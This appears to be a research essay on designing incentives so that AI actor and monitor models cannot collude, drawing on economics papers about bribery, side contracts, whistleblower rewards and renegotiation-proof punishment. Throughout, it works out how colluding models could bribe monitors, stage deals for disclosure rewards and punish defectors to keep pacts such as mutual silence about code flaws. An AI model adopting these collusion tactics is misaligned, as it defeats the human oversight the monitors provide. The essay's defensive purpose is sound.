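Suppose an actor with a stake of 10 wants a monitor to hide a flaw. Hiding it would cost the monitor either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and only the monitor knows which. If the actor offers 8, the monitor always accepts and the actor saves 2. If the actor offers 2, the monitor accepts half the time and the actor then saves 8, for an average of 4. So the actor offers 2, and half the time a deal that could have benefited both falls through. Asking the monitor for its true cost doesn't help, because a monitor with a cost of 2 would also say 8.

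### A secret bonus

The overseer can create this kind of private information on purpose. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, model officials who investigate possible offenders and can take bribes to destroy evidence. A government can often deter crime more cheaply if it varies how much officials stand to lose by taking bribes and hides from offenders which official has the most to lose.

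Suppose the actor has a stake of 10, which it loses if the monitor reports a flaw. The monitor earns a bonus for reporting, and transfers between the two are lossless. If the actor knows that the bonus is 5, it can buy silence for 5. Now suppose the overseer draws the bonus evenly between 0 and 10 and tells only the monitor. The mean is still 5, but the monitor refuses an offer of 5 half the time. The actor therefore pays 5 half the time and loses 10 half the time, so a flaw that the monitor finds costs it 7.5 on average. This is the actor's best offer, and offering 4 or 6 instead raises the average cost to 7.6. The monitor would always accept an offer of 10, but that would save the actor nothing.

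A known bonus rules out lossless deals only if it matches the stake. A secret bonus still allows them but makes them worse for the actor, and half the flaws the monitor finds reach the overseer instead of none.

Keeping bonuses secret can also achieve the same deterrence with a smaller average bonus. Suppose careless work saves the actor 5 and the monitor always finds the resulting flaw. A known bonus must be 5 to make carelessness unprofitable. The overseer could instead secretly give half its monitors a bonus of 5 and the other half nothing, for an average of 2.5. The actor can offer its monitor 5, which any monitor would accept, or a token amount, which only half would accept. Either way it loses about 5 on average. By Ortner and Chassang's formula, the scheme with the lowest average bonus, about 1.5, gives half the monitors nothing and the rest varying amounts up to 5. Smaller bonuses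 also give monitors less reason to invent flaws.

Ortner and Chassang compare such schemes to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor couldn't tell which inspectors would be hard to corrupt.

Adding secrecy can backfire if monitors already differ in ways the actor can't see, such as how reluctant they are to hide a flaw, whatever their bonus. A secret bonus helps the overseer if weak reluctance is more common than strong reluctance, but a known bonus works better if strong reluctance is more common. For example, if the chance that a monitor's reluctance is below x is (x/10)², the actor saves an average of 0.76 by offering bribes when the bonus is known to be 2, and 0.87 when it is secretly either 0 or 4. Ortner and Chassang prove that some secrecy helps whenever the actor's best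 bribe against a known bonus is no more than half its stake.

An overseer rarely knows how reluctance is distributed, but it can learn from the monitors' reports if their bonuses already vary. Suppose most monitors have a bonus of 5 and a few have 2 or 8. Monitors with a bonus of 2 report flaws in 6% of programs, those with a bonus of 5 in 10%, and those with a bonus of 8 in 16%. The average of 6% and 16% is 11%, which is higher than the 10% reported at a bonus of 5. By Ortner and Chassang's result, moving a few monitors from 5 to an even mix of 2 and 8 would reduce careless work. Comparing total reports before and after a change is less reliable, because the total can fall either when actors become more careful or when they bribe more successfully. Comparing reports across bonuses works only for small changes, and it assumes that a monitor's behaviour depends only on its own bonus.

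A monitor has to know its bonus but be unable to prove it to the actor. Claiming a high bonus isn't convincing, since every monitor would gain if the actor believed it. If training draws an AI monitor's bonus at random without revealing it, the monitor learns to respond to the average bonus. The overseer would have to state the bonus in the monitor's instructions, or train several monitors with different bonuses and stop the actor from telling them apart. The overseer could also vary how often it rechecks each monitor's clean reports.

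Before the monitor learns its bonus, it expects 5 on average and would agree to stay silent for slightly more than that. If the two models can make a binding deal at that point, keeping the bonus secret has no effect. The overseer should therefore tell the monitor its bonus before the monitor has any contact with the actor.

### The best side contract a third party could write

Two systems could bargain in more ways than a designer can check. In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, Laffont and Martimort (1997) study collusion between parties that don't know each other's private information. They imagine a third party that knows none of this information and wants to make the colluding parties as well off as possible.

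The third party proposes a binding side contract. If everyone accepts, each party privately tells the third party what it knows, and the contract fixes what they will all report to the overseer and who pays whom. The side payments must add up to zero. Each party must do at least as well under the contract as without it, and must have no reason to lie to the third party.

This third party is hypothetical. It represents the most that the colluders could achieve by negotiating, so rules that leave it nothing to offer should also withstand ordinary bargaining. The requirement that nobody lies to it limits collusion, because a party with valuable private information will reveal that information only if the side contract pays it to, and those payments can exceed the value of the deal.

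Laffont and Martimort's first result covers two agents whose contributions must be used in fixed proportions. Each agent has private information that takes one of two values, such as a high or a low cost. If one agent's information reveals nothing about the other's, the principal can do as well as if collusion were impossible.

The answer changes when the agents' information is positively correlated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) analyses a decision about a public good and finds that having to prevent collusion then leaves the principal worse off. Without collusion, even a slight correlation would let the principal use bets like those in peer scoring to get everything it wants. Colluding agents can coordinate their bets, so a slight correlation brings the principal only a slight benefit, and the principal gets close to its ideal outcome only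 when the correlation is almost perfect. The correlated case is more relevant to monitors that read the same program.

### When collusion costs the overseer nothing

In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) found a more general method, which they describe as selling the firm to the colluders. The principal sets payments so that its own payoff is the same whatever the agents do, and the agents take the remaining gain or loss.

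Their example is an auction, such as one for a testing job that either of two AI models can do. Each model privately knows what the job would cost it, and any cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In a standard auction, the lower bidder gets the job and the overseer pays it the higher bid, which averages 2/3. Colluding models can raise the price to 1 by having one of them bid 1.

In Che and Kim's version, the lower bidder still gets the job, but the overseer pays a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, which pays the lower bidder its bid. Each model's best bid is 1/2 plus a third of its cost. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The first model does the job and gains 0.3, and the second keeps 0.07. Since the overseer always pays 2/3 and the cheaper model already does the work, the two have nothing to gain by colluding.

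This method works for any number of agents if their private information is independent, they are risk-neutral, and they value payments alike. The principal can then get any payoff under collusion that it could get without collusion. The best rules for the principal sometimes waste part of the total gain, and the colluders would like to recover that part. But they would have to pay one another to reveal their private information, and Che and Kim show that those payments would exceed what the deal could bring in.

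With correlated information, the method generally fails for two agents but usually works for more. The exact condition is that, for some two agents, i and j, false reports by i produce patterns in the whole set of reports that j could not produce with any report. With four or more agents, this holds for almost every correlation structure. With three, at least one must have more than two possible pieces of information. The result assumes that all the agents collude. If only two of three agents collude, the loss that Laffont and Martimort found can return.

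Che and Kim also cover smaller groups of colluders when information is independent. The principal has to identify only two members of the group, and it makes those two bear the risk. The rules must also ensure that anyone outside the group would still want to take part and be honest even after learning what all the others know.

The most serious limitation for AI oversight is that Che and Kim's model assumes the principal's payoff depends only on the decision and the payments. That holds when an overseer needs a test run, because it benefits equally whichever model runs it. But when an overseer approves a program, its payoff also depends on whether the program has a flaw, which the monitors may be hiding. The overseer can then guarantee itself a fixed payoff only if it later finds out how well the program works and makes the models bear any loss.

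The method is also vulnerable to deals made before the agents agree to take part. If the two models' costs are 0.9 and 0.95, both lose money in the modified auction. Each would enter if it knew only its own cost, because a model with a high cost usually faces a cheaper rival and expects a small profit. If they compared costs first, both would refuse. *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) finds that the seller may still lose nothing to such collusion, for example if at least one bidder is outside the group or there are several rival groups. The problem may be smaller for AI models, since an overseer can usually assign them a task without asking.

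Two further conditions are hard to meet in practice. The agents have to bear all the risk, so a deployed model with a small budget might be unable to cover its losses. The overseer also has to know how likely each piece of private information is, and the agents have to agree with its estimates.

### Rewards for disclosing a deal

Secrecy makes it harder for parties to agree on a price, while rewarding disclosure makes it harder for them to trust each other after they agree. Competition authorities reward disclosure through leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a cartel of European truck makers. The European Commission fined its members €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

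In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed a similar reward for cases where a client pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and compares their answers. They used smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold deposits and pay them out automatically.

Under the main contract, each provider puts down a deposit d, and the client pays each one w for a correct answer. Computing the answer costs a provider c. If the answers match, the client pays both providers and returns their deposits. If they differ, a trusted third party recomputes the answer for a fee f. A provider that cheated loses its deposit. If the other provider was honest, it receives what is left of that deposit after the fee. Dong and colleagues prove that honest computation is the only equilibrium if d > c + f.

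Suppose w is 5, c is 3, f is 12 and d is 20. Two honest providers make 2 each. If both submit the same made-up answer, they make 5 each. But a provider that promises to cheat and then computes honestly makes 10, which is the usual 2 plus the 8 left of the other's deposit after f is deducted.

The providers can prevent such a betrayal with a side contract of their own. The leader, which proposes the deal, offers the follower a bribe, b, and each puts down a second deposit, t. A provider that breaks the deal while the other keeps it forfeits its second deposit. Dong and colleagues give two conditions under which each provider does best by keeping the deal, whatever the other does. The bribe must be smaller than c, or the leader would rather do the computation, and t must exceed z + d − b, where z is the gain from a successful betrayal, here 10. With a bribe of 1, t must be above 29, and this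 example sets it at 30.

The client counters with the traitor's contract, which lets the follower report the deal after the leader has signed the side contract and before signing it too. The follower then submits the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its second deposit and the bribe, and separately gives the client the right answer. The client calls in the third party, which finds that both submitted a wrong answer. Both lose their first deposits, but the client refunds the follower's deposit, pays the follower its normal fee and gives it what remains of the leader's deposit.

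| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute honestly | 2 | 2 |
| Both cheat and nobody reports | 4 | 6 |
| Follower breaks the side contract | 10 | −20 |
| Follower cheats as agreed and reports the deal | −21 | 11 |

The follower does best by reporting, so the leader never proposes a deal. Only the first provider to report can sign the traitor's contract, and it must deposit another 12. If it reports a deal when both providers were honest, it loses that deposit and gets −10 instead of 2.

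### Staged deals and counter-contracts

A reward for disclosing deals can itself make a deal profitable. Suppose an overseer pays 15 to a model that discloses a deal and fines the other party 10. Two models could make a deal just to report it, share the net gain of 5, and take turns paying the fine. To prevent this, the other party must lose at least k times what the reporter gains, both relative to honest play. If transfers are lossless (k = 1), the fine must be at least as large as the reward.

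The traitor's contract meets this condition. In the example, the reporter gains 9 compared with honest play and the leader loses 23. Together they end up with −10 instead of 4, so they can't profit by staging a deal. The client is no worse off than usual. It collects deposits worth 40, pays the third party 12 and the reporter 33, and spends a net 5 on one correct answer.

The providers could respond with a new side contract that destroys everything it holds whenever the client disputes two matching answers, which in this scheme happens only after a report. The follower would then lose its deposit of 30 and the bribe of 1 by reporting, which would leave it with −20 instead of 6 and make staying silent the better choice again. Dong and colleagues argue that the providers would gain nothing from a new side contract, because once the third party steps in, each provider's payoff depends only on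 whether it cheated, but that is true only of payments from the client.

The client could respond by disputing some matching answers at random. If it disputed 12% of them, two colluding providers would each average 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 20 = 2, no more than they make honestly, even if neither ever reported the other. When the providers are honest, random disputes would cost the client an average of 1.44 per task.

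Random disputes also protect those who report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an agent that can threaten to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. If the principal intervenes only after a report, each intervention reveals who reported, and the threat can silence everyone. The principal therefore has to make interventions a less reliable sign of a report. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes another approach, for pricing algorithms. The overseer promises to compensate the first algorithm to cut its price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs, and never has to pay if the promise works.

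*Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* (Wang, Ren and Song) argues that deposit schemes become ineffective over many rounds, because the profits from collusion increase and the cloud providers come to trust each other. It proposes adding certificates of reputation. But more rounds also give the overseer more data. In the model in *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021), the principal compares each agent's average output with what it would produce without collusion, and penalises both agents if both averages deviate. Detection becomes certain only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and over a finite number the agents can still profit from colluding.

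### What carries over to AI systems

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* sorts the tools people use against collusion into five groups and proposes an AI version of each. The table lists some of these proposals and the difficulties the paper raises.

| Human tool | AI version | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from tasks | A developer can redeploy a slightly altered model |
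| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first system to report, bounties for detecting deals | Systems may file false reports or collude without recognising it |
| Monitoring and audits | Full logs, random audits, replays of past interactions | Similar training can look like coordination |
| Market design | Sealed moves, delayed feedback, changing names | The same limits can hinder useful cooperation |
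| Governance | Independent oversight teams, staged deployment, human shutdown | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

Penalties have reduced collusion among simple learning systems. The paper describes simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without communicating. The researchers penalised prices above the market average, and collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose, almost disappearing at high penalties. They could apply the penalty without proving an agreement because they had a benchmark for the price. An overseer of monitors has no such benchmark unless it knows how many flaws the monitors should be finding.

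Leniency is harder to transfer, because it relies on a system having an internal representation of the deal it is meant to confess. Two models may have learned in training to pass each other's work without any such representation. For these cases, the paper suggests separate whistleblower agents, which are rewarded only for detecting collusion and gain nothing from the collusion itself. Their reports still need checking, and probabilities or a model's summary may take a lot of work to verify, so here too the overseer should reward only evidence it can test.

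A promise of immunity may also do little unless training has taught the model that it benefits from disclosing. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for a promised good outcome, which is a reason to doubt that a promise alone would be enough.

Private information may be scarcer among AI systems than among people. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' result suggests that a copy of the actor may know the actor too well to be a good monitor. But copies with the same weights can have different instructions. If the overseer puts a secret bonus in the monitor's instructions, a copy in the actor's role may know how the monitor would respond to any given bonus without knowing which bonus it has. The bonus stays secret only while the actor can't read those instructions. Transparency between programs can make a deal enforceable, and by revealing the bonus it would also remove an obstacle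 to agreeing on one.

Copying causes a different problem for fines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that a developer can replace a sanctioned model with a version whose parameters differ by 1%, and nobody has settled when an altered model counts as a new one. A group of models could also stage a deal and give the punishable role to a copy that is about to be shut down. The fine would then take nothing that the copy or its partners could still use, so the disclosure reward would be a net gain for the group.

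Deposits help here because the overseer holds them before the work starts and can keep them whatever happens to the model afterwards. The deposit has to come from resources the colluders would otherwise keep, such as a shared computing budget. If the overseer gives each new copy a fresh allowance to use as its deposit, the colluders lose nothing when the overseer takes it. An overseer that runs all the models can also record which ones derive from which and sanction the whole family. An overseer has much less control in an open market, where other companies decide when to copy or replace their models.

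## Keeping punishments credible

A fine or a forfeited deposit deters a model only if the model expects the overseer to collect it. Some punishments hurt the overseer as well as the models, so everyone may prefer to drop them when the time comes to carry them out. Economists call an arrangement renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to drop its threats at that stage. Colluding models face the same problem when they threaten each other.

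### An empty threat

Suppose an overseer announces that it will discard any program the actor and the monitor disagree about. The actor earns 30 if the overseer uses its program and nothing otherwise, and careful work takes effort worth 15. The actor works carelessly and says the program is sound, but the monitor finds an input that crashes it.

After paying the models, the overseer would gain 100 from a program that runs without trouble. There is a 30% chance that a customer triggers the crash, which would cost the overseer 150. Keeping the program is therefore worth 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 55, and discarding it is worth nothing. The overseer would keep it unless the chance of a crash were above two-thirds. An actor that foresees this will be careless, because careless work brings it 30 and careful work only 15.

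Now suppose the overseer keeps the program but moves 20 from the actor's account to the monitor's. The actor then gets 10 from careless work, so it does better by working carefully. The overseer still has its 55, and the monitor would object to cancelling the payment, so no change is acceptable to all three.

This transfer also fits the rule for a monitor's bonus, because the monitor gains exactly what the actor loses. The transfer doesn't stop a broader deal in which the actor is careless and the monitor hands back part of the 20. Such a deal saves the pair 15 in effort, so the overseer still needs evidence of quality from outside the pair.

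How well an empty threat to discard a disputed program deters carelessness depends on who has the bargaining power. If the overseer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can use the program and pay the actor almost nothing, which deters carelessness just as well as discarding the program would. If the overseer and the actor split the gain from keeping the program equally, each gets half of 55 + 30, or 42.5, and the actor earns more from a disputed program than from a sound one.

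### What two parties can still agree on in advance

*Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) analyzes what rules can achieve when the parties will renegotiate every wasteful outcome. It assumes that everyone can predict the result of the bargaining, that no other result would be better for everyone, and that nobody ends up worse off than under the outcome the rules prescribe.

In their main example, a seller can invest in an item to make it more valuable to a buyer. Both can see whether the seller has invested, but neither can prove it to a court. Say the investment costs 35 and raises the item's value to the buyer from 40 to 100, while the item is worth nothing to the seller.

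A contract might set a price of 99 and let the buyer refuse delivery, so that the seller earns a high price only by investing. But the buyer can refuse even if the seller has invested, and then bargain for a lower price. If they split the gain equally, the price is 50 with the investment and 20 without it. Investing raises the price by only 30, so the seller doesn't invest.

A more elaborate contract doesn't solve this. Suppose the contract requires both parties to report what happened, and the seller reports an investment while the buyer denies it. One of them is lying, but the court can't tell which, so it has to order the same thing whether or not the seller invested. The outcome can then differ only through the bargaining afterwards, which makes the buyer pay at most 30 more if the seller did invest. If the contract's prices for the two cases differed by more than 30, either the buyer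 or the seller would gain by starting a false dispute. Maskin and Moore conclude that the seller can recover at most "fifty cents of every dollar" of the benefit. Segal and Whinston (2002), in *The Mirrlees Approach to Mechanism Design with Renegotiation*, developed a more general method for working out such limits.

The limit arises because the two parties are in effect playing a constant-sum game. The buyer always ends up with the item, so their payoffs total 100 or 40 whatever they report, and anything that hurts one helps the other. Constant-sum payoffs help against side contracts, but here they prevent a contract from punishing both parties for disagreeing.

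An overseer is in the buyer's position when it can see how carefully an actor worked but can't prove it to anyone else. If the overseer can refuse the work and then bargain, the actor may not expect enough reward to justify being careful.

### Letting a third party collect

Adding a third party that can receive money removes the limit. In Maskin and Moore's version, the seller announces whether she has invested, and the price is 100 if she says yes and 40 if she says no. If she says yes, the buyer can challenge her, but then the sale is cancelled and he pays a fine to the third party. With these numbers, their formula gives a fine of 65.

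If the seller invested, a challenge leaves the buyer with 50 − 65 = −15 after bargaining, so he accepts the price of 100 and breaks even. If she didn't, he would lose 60 by accepting but only 45 by challenging, so he challenges. The seller then gets 20 instead of the 40 she would have earned by telling the truth. Investing now raises her income by 60, well above its cost.

*Renegotiation-proof Mechanism Design* (Neeman and Pavlov, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming the designer knows how the bargaining will go. With at least three parties who all know the facts, any rule with efficient outcomes can survive renegotiation. Two parties report the facts, and if their reports differ, both pay a large fine to a third.

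With only two parties, the payments have to be exactly right. In one of their examples, a seller values an item at 1 and a buyer values it at either 0 or 2. The buyer reports a value and pays more if he takes the item. Any extra price between 0 and 2 gets an honest report if the two can't renegotiate, but only an extra price of exactly 1 does if they can. At 1.5, a buyer who values the item at 2 could report 0, decline it, and then offer the seller 1.25. She would accept because the item is worth only 1 to her, and he would save 0.25 by lying. If the seller's value can also vary, between 1 and 3, no rule works.

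When the two parties are models, the overseer can collect the fines itself, and it has no reason to waive money it receives. But fining both models whenever they disagree gives them a reason to agree. If each pays 20 after a disagreement, a monitor that reports a flaw costs the pair 40, which they can avoid by agreeing that the program is sound. Neeman and Pavlov's result covers only one party breaking the rules on its own, so it does not rule out this kind of collusion.

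### Fines between the models

If one model pays a fine to the other, the two have nothing to renegotiate and get no reward for agreeing. The difficulty is knowing which model should pay. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* shows when hard evidence can identify that model.

Its result covers two agents who both know the truth, while the person setting the rules does not. Each agent makes a claim about what is true and presents evidence. An agent pays the other 1 if it can't support its own claim with the evidence it would have if the claim were true, and 2 if the other's evidence refutes the claim. The units are large enough that no verdict is worth as much as 1 to either agent, so avoiding a fine always matters more than getting a preferred verdict. The outcome the rules aim for must also be efficient for the two agents.

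Suppose a program is either sound or flawed and the overseer wants a different outcome in each case. These fines make honesty the only equilibrium if one of two conditions holds:

- One of the models can prove a flaw when there is one, and can prove soundness when there isn't.
- Both models can prove a flaw when there is one, and neither can disprove a false claim of a flaw.

When there are more than two states, every pair that calls for different outcomes must meet one of the conditions, and either state in the pair can be treated as the "flawed" one. The conditions are necessary as well as sufficient if the rules must work whatever the agents want and however they renegotiate.

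The second condition holds if the actor and the monitor can each produce an input that crashes a flawed program. A model loses 1 if it reports a flaw without producing such an input, and loses 2 if it reports that a flawed program is sound and the other model produces one.

The most common case in AI oversight meets neither condition. Often only the monitor can demonstrate the flaw, and nobody can prove that a program is sound. Suppose the actor admits to a flaw, but the monitor says the program is sound and presents no evidence. Either the monitor is hiding an input that exposes the flaw, or the actor is confessing falsely to collect a fine. The overseer would have to punish the monitor in the first case and the actor in the second, but it can't tell the cases apart. It also can't fine both, because a fine on one model is paid to the other.

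The transfer of 20 in the earlier example avoids this problem because the actor pays it for every flaw the monitor demonstrates, including flaws the actor has admitted, so the monitor always gains by producing the input. However, honest actors sometimes pay too, whereas the theorem requires that honest agents never do. To spare them, an overseer could give the actor the monitor's testing tools, or use a monitor that can also prove a program sound.

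### How colluding models punish each other

In the effort example, two debaters can sustain a deal to coast by threatening to work hard in every later debate if either cheats. But carrying out the threat would give each debater 0.4 per debate, instead of the 0.5 they get from coasting. After a betrayal, the cheater could propose going back to coasting, and the other debater would gain by agreeing. If both expect this, the threat doesn't deter cheating and the deal collapses.

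*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) turns this objection into a test. It starts with an equilibrium in which no player would gain by being the only one to depart from the plan, even after someone has cheated. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if following the plan from one point onwards is never better for both players than following it from another. Endless mutual punishment fails this test because both debaters prefer the plan as it stood before anyone cheated.

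A different punishment passes this test. The cheat has to coast for one debate while the other debater works, and then both go back to coasting. In that debate, the cheat gets 0.1 and the other debater gets 0.8. The cheat would like to skip the punishment, but the other debater would get 0.3 less by agreeing to skip it.

Cheating brings a debater 0.8 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.3. In the next debate it gets 0.1 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.4. With δ as the weight on the next debate, the deal holds if

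0.3 ≤ δ × 0.4, or δ ≥ 0.75

The cheat must also be willing to accept its punishment. If it works when it should coast, it gets 0.4 instead of 0.1, again a gain of 0.3. The punishment then starts over in the next debate and the cheat loses 0.4, so the condition is the same as before.

Endless punishment also requires patience of 0.75. No harsher punishment could lower this threshold, because a debater can always secure 0.4 by working. With a prize of W, both punishments require patience of 1 − 0.25/W. Renegotiation therefore changes the form of the deal but doesn't rule it out, and an overseer shouldn't rely on colluders forgiving each other.

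Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that renegotiation doesn't raise the patience needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they call this atypical. In general, sufficiently patient players can keep a deal if each can be punished in a way that leaves it worse off than under the deal, even if it responds as well as it can, and leaves the other player at least as well off as under the deal. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) corrects an error in the proof of this general result, under slightly more demanding conditions. The calculation for the debaters doesn't depend on that proof.

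Some deals fail this test. In a version of stone-paper-scissors where a player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie, two players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. But any strategy that keeps one player's payoff low keeps the other's at least as low, so they are left with the average of 1/3 each that they get from playing at random. Lopsided deals can also fail. When two firms compete on price, a deal to share the largest possible profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32% of it.

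Deals between AI overseers will often be renegotiation-proof. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are sufficiently patient. Punishment is especially easy in debate and mutual review because they set up each model to profit at the other's expense. If one of the two code reviewers that let each other's flaws through breaks the pact, it can make amends by staying silent the next time while the other reports it. The reviewer that cheated gains 1 and then loses 3, so the pact holds if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as with endless mutual reporting.

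The new kind of punishment can even make a deal easier to keep. When two monitors score each other and agree to always report "clean", the earlier patience threshold of 2/3 applies if they return to honest reporting after a betrayal. If the wronged monitor instead reports "flaw" once, whatever it has seen, while the cheat reports "clean", the cheat loses 6L/9. Cheating gained it only 2L/9, so the threshold falls to 1/3. A designer who considers only the most obvious punishment may therefore overestimate how safe a scheme is.

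Farrell and Maskin doubt that their test is right for three or more players, because a smaller group might renegotiate on its own. The test also assumes that players can talk after a betrayal. If the overseer blocks messages between models, the models will find it harder to make a deal, but also harder to call off a mutual punishment. Among debaters, this doesn't change how patient they must be to sustain a deal.

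### Training and deployment

An overseer's own threats are most credible during training. The overseer loses nothing by taking 20 points of reward from a model, and software can deduct them before anyone can bargain. Throwing away a piece of training work wastes only the computing time spent on it. The overseer might still relent if its penalties were making the model less useful, for instance by teaching a monitor to keep quiet about flaws it isn't sure of.

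Stopping a deployed system can be very expensive. Suppose a model handles orders worth 1,000 a day to a company, and replacing it would take four days. Suspending it for misconduct would cost the company 4,000 and wouldn't undo the damage. A fine taken from the model's computing budget is easier to enforce, provided the model can still do its job with what is left.

The overseer might carry out a threat that hurts it in order to protect its reputation. In the example of the disputed program, suppose that waiving the rule once would make actors careless from then on, so that each later program would be worth 55 instead of 100. If the overseer discards the disputed program, it loses 55 now but gains 45 on every later one, so discarding is worthwhile if it expects at least two more. But the actor can propose an exception just this once. If both sides believe the rule will apply again next time,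 both gain by waiving it now, just as the two debaters would gain by forgetting a betrayal.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the overseer commits to its reward schedule. They note that in practice the overseer might revise the schedule in response to what the agents have done, and they leave that problem to future work.

### Ways for an overseer to commit

The simplest device is to publish the rule and every decision made under it. Each exception then weakens the rule for every model that learns of it, so the overseer has a reason not to make one. The record helps only if there are few exceptions. In the example of the disputed program, careful work earns the actor 15, while careless work earns it 30 if the overseer waives the rule. The actor will therefore be careless if the overseer waives the rule more than half the time.

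When penalties are automatic, no one has to decide whether to impose them. The smart contracts that Dong and colleagues designed for cloud providers work this way, because the program already holds the deposits when a dispute begins. Maskin and Moore consider a random payment that a machine carries out instantly, leaving the parties no time to renegotiate. If both parties dislike risk, this can punish them both without a third party. Maskin and Moore disagree about whether it is practical. Maskin has argued elsewhere that fully rational parties should be able to commit not to renegotiate, and Moore has argued against this.

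*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes circuit breakers, among other measures. An automatic halt is a weak threat if the operator can restart the system a minute later, so someone else should control restarts. Automatic penalties also apply to honest mistakes. If such mistakes cause a dispute in one job in twenty, and a disputed program is worth 55, an overseer that discards every disputed program loses an average of 2.75 per job. The overseer would lose nothing if the penalty were a transfer between the models instead.

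An outside adjudicator can enforce a penalty that the overseer would be tempted to waive, because the adjudicator doesn't lose the 55. Within a company, the same paper's proposal to separate oversight from operation has a similar effect, because the people who decide on a suspension would not be the ones who miss their targets when the system stops.

Maskin and Moore warn that an adjudicator who collects fines may collude with one of the two parties. Such an adjudicator also profits from disputes, so paying a flat fee and sending the fines elsewhere is safer.

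A mediator can also make renegotiation harder by telling the parties different things. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2024) shows that, in a standard model of contract renegotiation, this private information can completely offset the losses that the threat of renegotiation would cause. A secret bonus hinders bribery for much the same reason.

Good evidence can reduce the overseer's need to commit to a response in advance. Hart and colleagues, cited by Bergemann and colleagues, study when voluntary disclosure of evidence leads to the same outcome as a reward rule fixed in advance. If a monitor can show the overseer a crash that makes the program worthless, the overseer will discard the program without having promised to.

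## Testing whether deals form

The calculations so far depend on estimates of what the models value and what they know about each other. A designer can check those estimates by giving models a chance to make a deal and seeing whether they take it.

### A test with one actor and one monitor

Suppose testers plant flaws in the programs an actor submits. The actor loses 10 points if the monitor reports a flaw, and the monitor earns a bonus for reporting it. Before the report, the actor offers the monitor nearly all of its 10 points for a clean review. Transfers lose a fifth of their value (k = 0.8), so the monitor would receive about 8 points. Both models can gain from the deal only if the bonus is below 8 points.

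The testers repeat this offer with bonuses of 2, 6 and 10. A monitor that acts to maximise its points accepts at 2 and 6 and refuses at 10. If it accepts at 2 but refuses at 6, it behaves as though hiding a flaw loses it between 2 and 6 points in addition to the bonus, and the designer can add that loss to the payoff table. If it accepts at all three, its points don't explain its behaviour, and a calculation based on them won't predict what it does in use.

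A monitor that refuses the deal at every bonus may object to hiding flaws, or it may not understand how the points work. Testers can check by offering an openly permitted trade with the same point values, such as swapping two harmless tasks. If the monitor refuses that too, its earlier refusals are weak evidence about collusion.

The run with a bonus of 10 also serves as the control, because the safe range for these numbers is 8 to 12.5 and no deal can be profitable within it. The tasks, messages and wording should stay the same across runs, so that only the payoffs differ. A bonus of 14 would be a poor control because the agents could then profit by faking flaws together.

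Testers should first enforce the payment themselves, so that a deal depends only on whether both models want it. They can then stop enforcing it and vary the chance that the two models meet again. In the effort example, a deal between debaters needs that chance to be at least 75%, so useful settings are 50%, 90% and a series whose last debate both sides know in advance. If a deal holds at 50%, something other than the threat of future punishment must be supporting it.

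Experiments should separately test the effect of what models know about their partners. One group of models is told nothing about their partners, a second is told that their partners are copies of them, and a third can read their partners' instructions. A fourth group should receive false information about their partners, because some models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

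Points offered in a prompt may also have little effect on a model, as promised outcomes did in Zhou and Ackerman's test. Researchers can run a test that takes more resources, training some pairs on rewards that allow a joint gain and other pairs on rewards that don't, then comparing how many planted flaws each group reports. This can reveal a tacit deal that the models learned without either of them making an offer.

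### Models that don't learn from their rewards

Training models to test whether deals form is informative only if the models learn from their rewards. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator learned from the gap between its probabilities and labels supplied by a stronger model. The prover's reward encouraged it to expose the estimator's mistakes and to reach correct answers.

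Neither the prover nor the estimator improved much. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover remained almost identical to the model it started from. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about one half.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that standard training doesn't find, and they argue that the small size of their models doesn't fully explain the failure. That is hard to judge because they also report limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy labels. Their prover barely changed, so its behavior doesn't show where its incentives would have led, and Kenton and colleagues' larger debaters did learn from their rewards. The estimator's reward also wasn't the negative of the prover's, so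 the experiment didn't test constant-sum debate.

The experiment didn't examine collusion, but it shows how a test for collusion could mislead. Models that can't learn to win a debate probably can't learn to lose one on purpose either. Testers should therefore include a task in which cooperation is easy, permitted and well rewarded. If a pair of models doesn't learn to cooperate on that task, the absence of deals in the main test is no evidence that the scheme is safe.

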